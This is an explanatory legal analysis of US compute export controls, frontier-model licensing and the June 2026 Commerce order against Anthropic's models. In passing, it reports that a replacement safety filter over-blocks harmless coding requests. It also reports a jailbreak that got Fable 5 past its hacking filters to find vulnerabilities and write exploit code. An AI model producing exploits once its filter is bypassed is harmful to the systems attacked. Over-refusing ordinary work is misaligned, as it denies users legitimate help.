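# Compute access controls and frontier model licensing: legal criteria, transparency, court review and equal treatment

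## What compute controls and model licences are, and what courts can check

Compute access controls are government restrictions on who may buy or use compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) on which companies train and run AI models. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Under frontier model licensing, their developers would need official permission to train them, release them or let certain people use them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It has no statute that licenses models, but in June 2026 it used export law to make one company withdraw two models. Much of the debate since then has been about whether Congress should replace such improvised measures with a licensing system, and what that system would need to withstand a court challenge.

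### Where a government can act

Compute is easiest to control when chips are sold, because few companies make advanced chips and each one has to be physically shipped to its buyer. American law treats these chips as dual-use technology, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export them. How hard that licence is to get depends on the review policy. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse by default, to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

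A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing capacity over the internet fell outside its export rules. Data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts some of this rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's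 speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The licence is still for the chip rather than the rental, but the rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

Training is a much less settled point of control. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats it as one of three points where approval regulation could apply, alongside release of the finished model and access to it over the internet. It proposes that the developer make its safety case before development starts, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. American federal law requires no such permission for a training run. A regulator deciding whether to approve one would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, so it would probably rely on proxies such as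 the amount of compute.

Release is different because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

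Most users never handle a model's weights. They send queries to a model on the developer's own servers. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 cut off this hosted access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) doubts that export law clearly covers it. He writes that the House of Representatives felt it necessary to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January because foreign use of American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. A control on weights alone would instead affect the developer's foreign employees, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

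### Licence, notification, voluntary test, emergency order

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, so if the government does not respond, the applicant has to wait. Under a duty to notify, the developer tells the government and can go ahead without a response. Under voluntary testing, the developer can refuse the test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is voluntary on paper. It asks developers to give agencies 30 days with a new model before other "trusted partners" (organisations chosen to use a model before its general release) receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of licensing or preclearance.

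An emergency order lets the government suspend or restrict a product before the full decision procedure has run. The product is usually already lawful and perhaps already on sale. BIS can achieve a similar effect with an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company immediately and without a public rule. The letter is formally a licensing measure, but it works as a suspension if the company's model is already in public use.

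Some designs fall in between. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

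A control can move from one of these categories to another in practice. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how China began with a registry of algorithms and a security assessment for public AI services, but regulators later withheld approval until a model also satisfied them politically. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar charge against Washington. Two weeks after the June 12 order, OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The think tank infers the pressure largely from the timing, and OpenAI mentioned only a request. Still,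 the government had just shut down a competitor's models, and that probably influenced OpenAI's decision.

### What a court asks

A company can challenge any of these measures in an American court on several grounds, including that the agency lacked statutory authority. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, so even a sensible order is invalid if no statute authorizes it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret unclear statutes themselves and no longer defer to the agency's reading. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political weight. Mark and Scher conclude that a general approval system for AI would need a new act of Congress.

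Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency making a general rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers the significant ones when it issues the final text. The exceptions are broad, particularly for military and foreign affairs. An agency may also issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS issued its remote-access rule this way in November. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and comments stay open until January 19, 2027.

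The agency also has to give reasons. A court judges the reasons the agency gave at the time, not better ones that government lawyers offer later. It normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and whether its evidence supports its explanation. If the decision passes, the judge must uphold it, even if he or she would have decided differently. The test is modest, but an order with no findings to support it would be unlikely to pass.

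Congress exempted BIS's export control work under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and court review. An exporter therefore has to argue mainly that BIS exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

Court review is even weaker when a decision involves national security, whether or not the APA applies. Judges interpret statutes for themselves, but they hesitate to second-guess an official's prediction that something is dangerous, partly because they lack the expertise and partly because the evidence may be classified. This reluctance, called deference, helps explain results like the 2–1 appeals court decision reported in Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

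Due process is a constitutional right, so Congress cannot legislate it away. Before the government takes away liberty or property, the person affected must have notice and a chance to respond, though in an emergency the hearing may come afterwards. Courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. The difficulty for an AI developer is showing that it has a legally protected liberty or property interest. A company whose licence the government revokes has a stronger claim than one still waiting for its first. Mark and Scher think the due-process risk to an approval system is small, but they advise legislators to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

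European courts instead test whether a measure is proportionate. It must be suitable for a legitimate aim and necessary to it, meaning that nothing less restrictive would work as well, and its burdens must not be out of proportion to the aim. Where lawmakers face complex technical or political choices, the EU's Court of Justice applies the test leniently and intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. Still, European courts ask directly whether a milder measure would have worked, which American courts mostly ask in passing. In reviewing the June 12 order, they would ask whether better filters on dangerous queries could have replaced a ban on every foreign user.

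### Whether to license at all

Academics were discussing licences for frontier models well before any government had stopped one. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues described dangers that mostly had not yet occurred. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread quickly. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting to help regulators anticipate developments, and a means of enforcement, with licensing as one option.

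In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says that uncertainty is why Anthropic, the company he runs, long asked for little more than transparency laws. He argues that rules written too early would probably have missed the real risks. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in the spring of 2026. The June essay proposes a system modelled on aviation, in which qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, subject to "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

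Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, objected that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. The worry about incumbents is reasonable, since large companies absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. A high compute threshold would address much of this worry, but it would not reduce delay, which is presumably what the DMV comparison is about.

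OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about most of the dangers but rejects the veto. Its June paper would have the developer decide whether to release a model, publish what the evaluators found and explain how it responded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls Anthropic's framework "a sharply different answer" on this point. OpenAI's tone had hardened by September, when its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national regulation and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He still presented the June paper as the path to a federal framework, so counting OpenAI as a supporter of licensing would go too far.

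The main argument against licensing concerns political power. Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials can extract concessions from a developer that has finished a model and needs only government approval to earn revenue from it. Officials might require a safeguard against cyber weapons this year, and a later administration might require that the model stop disagreeing with federal policy. He prefers a voluntary approach, as do Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier. By Loesel's account, Ball and Frazier proposed that companies give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law.

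China is an imperfect comparison, because American companies can go to independent courts. But the mechanism Loesel describes requires only official discretion and a company that cannot wait. People who disagree with him about the remedy share his fear. The Center for American Progress, on the left, imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. It proposes legislation creating a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress.

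When Loesel wrote in May, it still seemed that without a licensing statute there would be no government gatekeeper. The June 12 order weakened that assumption. If existing export law already lets the Commerce Department switch off a model, then without a licensing statute there is still a gatekeeper, but one with no published criteria. This seems to be the strongest argument for legislating, and Rozenshtein reaches much the same conclusion. Opponents can reply that Congress could narrow the export powers instead, and that a licensing statute would make the gatekeeper permanent, with safeguards that depend on courts that defer most when officials invoke national security.

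### The American sequence in 2026

- **January 15:** BIS opens exports of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review.
- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected partners.
- **May 5:** More leading developers join CAISI's voluntary testing, by Loesel's account.
- **June 2:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 5:** Trump signs a memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11, which the Congressional Research Service treats as a companion to the order.
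- **June 10:** Amodei publishes his essay.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic withdraws both for everyone.
- **June 26:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request.
- **July 8:** The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad launch, according to press reports cited by the Center for American Progress.
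- **Early August:** The administration finalises its voluntary testing framework, still unpublished in mid-October according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.
- **August:** A federal judge in San Francisco finds one Pentagon designation of Anthropic unlawful, Press Rundown reports.
- **By late August:** Members of Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
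- **September 25:** The federal appeals court in Washington upholds a second Pentagon designation of Anthropic, made under a different law.
- **September 29:** Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord, as reported by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- **October 4:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead on AI, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
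- **November 19:** The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect and removes the export control on model weights.
- **December 3:** The six companies agree to hire outside auditors by December 31, still voluntarily, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

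## Legal authority: the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 was the first use of American export law to take a commercial AI model off the market. Commerce lifted the order after eighteen days and no court ruled on it, so it remains unclear whether the department had the power to issue it. Bloomberg obtained and published the department's letter, and lawyers have analyzed its legal basis in some detail.

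### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

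David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in a post that Rozenshtein quotes. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reported that he also said the administration imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks that the privacy association IAPP reprinted, that officials had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

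Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its later tests found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order denied attackers very little. These are the company's own tests, and its June 12 statement had not mentioned any exploit code. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

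The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before the company transferred either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic could not reliably check users' status in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

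Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

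By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and compute for official testing. Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in the letter that eased the controls. This resembles the bargaining Loesel warned about in May, although these concessions concern security rather than political content.

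### The two provisions Lutnick cited

BIS usually controls exports by publishing a list of items and the destinations for which each one needs a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement outside that list by sending a company an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment, covering dealings with particular counterparties and often as a first step towards a public rule. In August 2022, for example, Commerce told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to ship its best chips to China, then issued the public rule in October. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreign person.

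Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS issues under ECRA. It allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, or to a military-intelligence user from one of them. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers a few heavily embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. Military-intelligence users are intelligence or reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use must involve making, running or maintaining military equipment that supports such a body.

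One advantage of this provision for the government is that it applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not the item is on the control list. Legion LegalTech, the customer that later sued, argued that no control classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, but a letter under this section does not require one. Mayer Brown also accepts that there was public evidence of a risk involving foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. Commerce could add that Anthropic could not tell which foreign accounts belonged to the GRU.

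The scope of the order is much harder to defend. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports", but Lutnick required one for all exports of the models. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and it asks applicants for everything they know about the military-intelligence use. An application to let a Canadian programmer use Fable 5 to build legal software would have no such use to report, but as the rule is written it would still start from a presumption of denial. An order limited to the listed countries would have been much easier to defend, and Anthropic could probably have kept the models running elsewhere.

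The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. In the text on FindLaw, Congress told the Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and allowed interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress plainly had is-informed letters in mind. But under subsection (a), several agencies take part in identifying a technology, and they must consider whether other countries are developing it and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The process must also include a notice and comment period.

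Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said none was required because an is-informed letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That may well be right about section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817, under which a technology becomes subject to control only through an interagency process.

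The government can reply that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait months for public comments, so "interim" must cover the period before identification. It might also point out that BIS invited comments in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included neural networks. But "interim" can instead refer to the time between identifying a technology and publishing full regulations. This reading seems closer to the text, because Congress described interim controls as one way to control technology that the agencies have already identified.

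BIS had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown notes that once BIS knew which technical parameters concerned it, it could publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the main list. BIS did this in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite images. Such a control takes effect quickly, but it applies to every company whose product fits the description.

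### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If letting someone use a hosted model is none of these, the order fails however dangerous the model was. The government's starting point is reasonable. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, as the export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and a frontier model is an obvious dual-use capability. The difficulty is in the definitions, which differ for users abroad and foreign users in the United States.

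For a user abroad, the test in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* is whether someone has shipped or transmitted an item out of the country. When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt, Anthropic's weights stay on its servers and Anthropic sends back only the answer. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

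Under the deemed-export rule, giving a foreign user in California access to a model is an export only if Anthropic releases technology or source code to that user. Technology or source code is released when an inspection reveals it to the foreign person, or when it is exchanged in speech or writing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Fable 5 and finds the government's position "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

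The deemed-export theory probably does hold for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. He also notes that a control on weights could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

BIS's past treatment of cloud services also counts against the order. In addition to its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS issued one in 2011, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website in June. BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce can argue that these opinions concerned ordinary software and computing capacity, not a model that can write cyberattacks, and an agency may change its position.

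Commerce's best argument for treating access as release is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers part of the original's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review's essay responds with the example of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. BIS expressly excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

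The object-code comparison helps only with foreign users in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. A better objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of queries. The risk of distillation could justify limits on heavy use, or action against accounts that appear to be copying the model, but a single question about a contract is not a transfer of Fable 5.

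Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt under section 734.7, which excludes published software from the regulations. Fable 5 was on sale to almost anyone, so if access to a model counts as receiving the model, Anthropic had arguably already published it. Commerce would answer that Anthropic had published a service and kept the software to itself. That is true, but it comes close to conceding that access is not an export. The argument would be much weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

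Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the question of release. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled cyber tool, the answer itself could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have sent it. The theory could apply to technology for developing "intrusion software", which BIS already controls. But BIS exempts the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people who can fix them, and by Anthropic's account the jailbreak produced mostly that kind of work.

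The theory also does not match what Lutnick wrote. He put the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The answers also do not exist until a user asks for them, so banning all access in advance amounts to controlling potential access. Rozenshtein recognises this gap and thinks Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. His theory would support an order to block certain kinds of answer much better than the order Lutnick sent.

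### Why emergency powers fit no better

The obvious alternative is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the statute behind most American sanctions. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict the supply of some cloud-based services to Russia, so, unlike under export law, it would not have to show that anyone had exported a model.

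But Congress limited IEEPA through the Berman Amendment, which forbids the President to use the statute to restrict trade in "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is uncertain whether a model's answers would qualify, because the Treasury reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist, and Fable 5 writes its answers on request.

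The government would also need a suitable emergency. Harvard Law Review's essay finds Executive Order 13873, the 2019 declaration about information technology linked to foreign adversaries, a poor fit because it concerns technology coming into the United States. That declaration would be an especially strained reason to cut off Canadians. The President could declare a new emergency, but the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter for acting on it.

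Section 4817(b)(4) bars the Secretary from using the emerging-technology power on anything that IEEPA's exemptions cover, and the Berman Amendment is one of those exemptions. Lutnick took on that restriction by citing section 4817. The essay is therefore not quite right, for this order, to describe the Berman Amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack.

### Questions from Congress and the Legion suit

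Four House members, two from each party, raised many of these points with Lutnick on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide. The notice requirement exists, although they cited the wrong paragraph for it.

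In his July testimony, Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. A Democratic member asked whether the government had any authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The voluntary testing framework therefore depends partly on a power that no court has examined.

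The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and asked the court to suspend the order during the case. A customer has to show that its loss was caused by the government and not by its supplier's independent choice. This is presumably why the complaint, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had about 90 minutes to comply.

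*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a decision because the company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time and told reporters it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A developer with a finished model has strong reasons to settle quickly, and once it does, its customers lose their reason to sue. The next order of this kind could therefore easily escape court review too.

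### How courts now read broad delegations

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* describes ECRA as giving the President "broad legislative authority" over dual-use exports. That breadth would have helped the government a good deal under *Chevron*, the doctrine by which judges for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since around the time Congress passed the statute. BIS's consistent view here is the one in its cloud opinions, which contradicts the June letter.

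*Loper Bright* leaves agencies the discretion that Congress gave them. ECRA directs the Secretary to establish "appropriate controls", so Commerce would still largely decide how strict a licence requirement to impose. A judge would decide whether something is an export and whether the agencies have identified a technology under subsection (a).

However, *Loper Bright* rests on the APA, and Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the APA's provisions on court review. A challenger may therefore have to argue that the order was *ultra vires*, or wholly outside the agency's powers. The Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed, and it limited them to cases where an agency has plainly gone beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. A strained reading of "release" might survive that test, but the ban in section 4817(b)(4)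 is a specific prohibition, so the argument about informational materials could matter more than the argument about exports.

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a little-used provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious because the agency claimed to have found such a large power in an old statute and because Congress had considered similar programmes without enacting them. Much of this applies to the June order. Commerce had never used export law this way, the models had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count, and a bill to cover remote access was pending in Congress. But an eighteen-day restriction on one company is minor compared with a change to the national electricity supply, and some justices think the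 doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

The Court divided on that last point in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, its February 2026 ruling on tariffs the administration had imposed under IEEPA. That statute lets the President "regulate" imports, and six justices held that this word does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs at all. So no majority supported using the doctrine against a national security measure, but a majority did refuse to find a large and separate power in a general verb, even in a declared emergency. The comparison with the June order has limits, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, whereas ECRA is meant for restricting exports for security reasons.

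If Congress wants the government to be able to switch off a model, these cases suggest that it should grant that power explicitly. A statute would have to state that it covers the use of a hosted model and define that use, rather than rely on the terms "export" and "release". The Remote Access Security Act would do this for foreign users of controlled technology. It would not give the government authority over Americans, whom the June order reached only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A power to stop domestic release would therefore need a separate provision.

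Congress would also have to say what finding triggers the power, which official makes it, and whether an order to a single company can come before the interagency process or only after it. Otherwise the dispute over "interim" controls would happen again. Congress would also have to decide whether a model's answers count as informational materials under an exemption it last revised in 1994, when the listed examples included microfiche and CD-ROMs.

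## Which chips, models and developers a regime covers

Even if Congress granted an explicit power over models, it would have to define which models the power covers, and a company would want to know whether its product is covered before spending a billion dollars on it. Existing laws and bills base coverage on a chip's speed, the compute used to train a model, the developer's size, or what the model can do. Some also let an official designate a particular model. A company can usually work out a chip's speed, its own training compute and its own revenue in advance. It finds out what a model can do only after training it, and it may learn of a designation only when the official makes it.

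### Chip performance

American export rules list advanced chips under entry 3A090, which classifies them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), or trillions of operations per second times bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only "dense" operations, so the exporter has to ignore the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

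A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the stricter part of the entry, whatever its other features. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 989 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368, about half the threshold.

Two lower TPP thresholds apply in combination with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 is covered if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is covered if its density is at least 3.2. These thresholds date from 2023 and remained in the entry after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025)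 corrected it. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of 2.9. It misses the first test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density, margins so small that they are almost certainly deliberate.

| Chip | Trillion dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
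| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |

Nvidia had done this before, in response to the original 2022 test. That test restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* sets out. Nvidia's A800 calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but had a slower link. BIS then dropped the link-speed condition in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new thresholds.

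In April 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. Memory bandwidth mattered because a chip answering users' queries often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory bandwidth, so the January 2026 rule sets a limit on each. Applications for China and Macau can qualify for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The MI325X is just under the TPP limit.

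Chip thresholds give manufacturers very clear notice of what is covered, but they also allow them to design products just below the line. Officials who still think such a product is dangerous then send an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement without advance notice. This problem probably can't be avoided entirely, though BIS could reduce it by setting thresholds for the chip features that matter for running models as well as for training them.

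### Training compute

A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the total.

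A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe both approaches. The hardware estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reach. At 40% of peak, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Reserving that many chips takes planning, so a developer will normally know well before the end of a training run whether it will cross a threshold.

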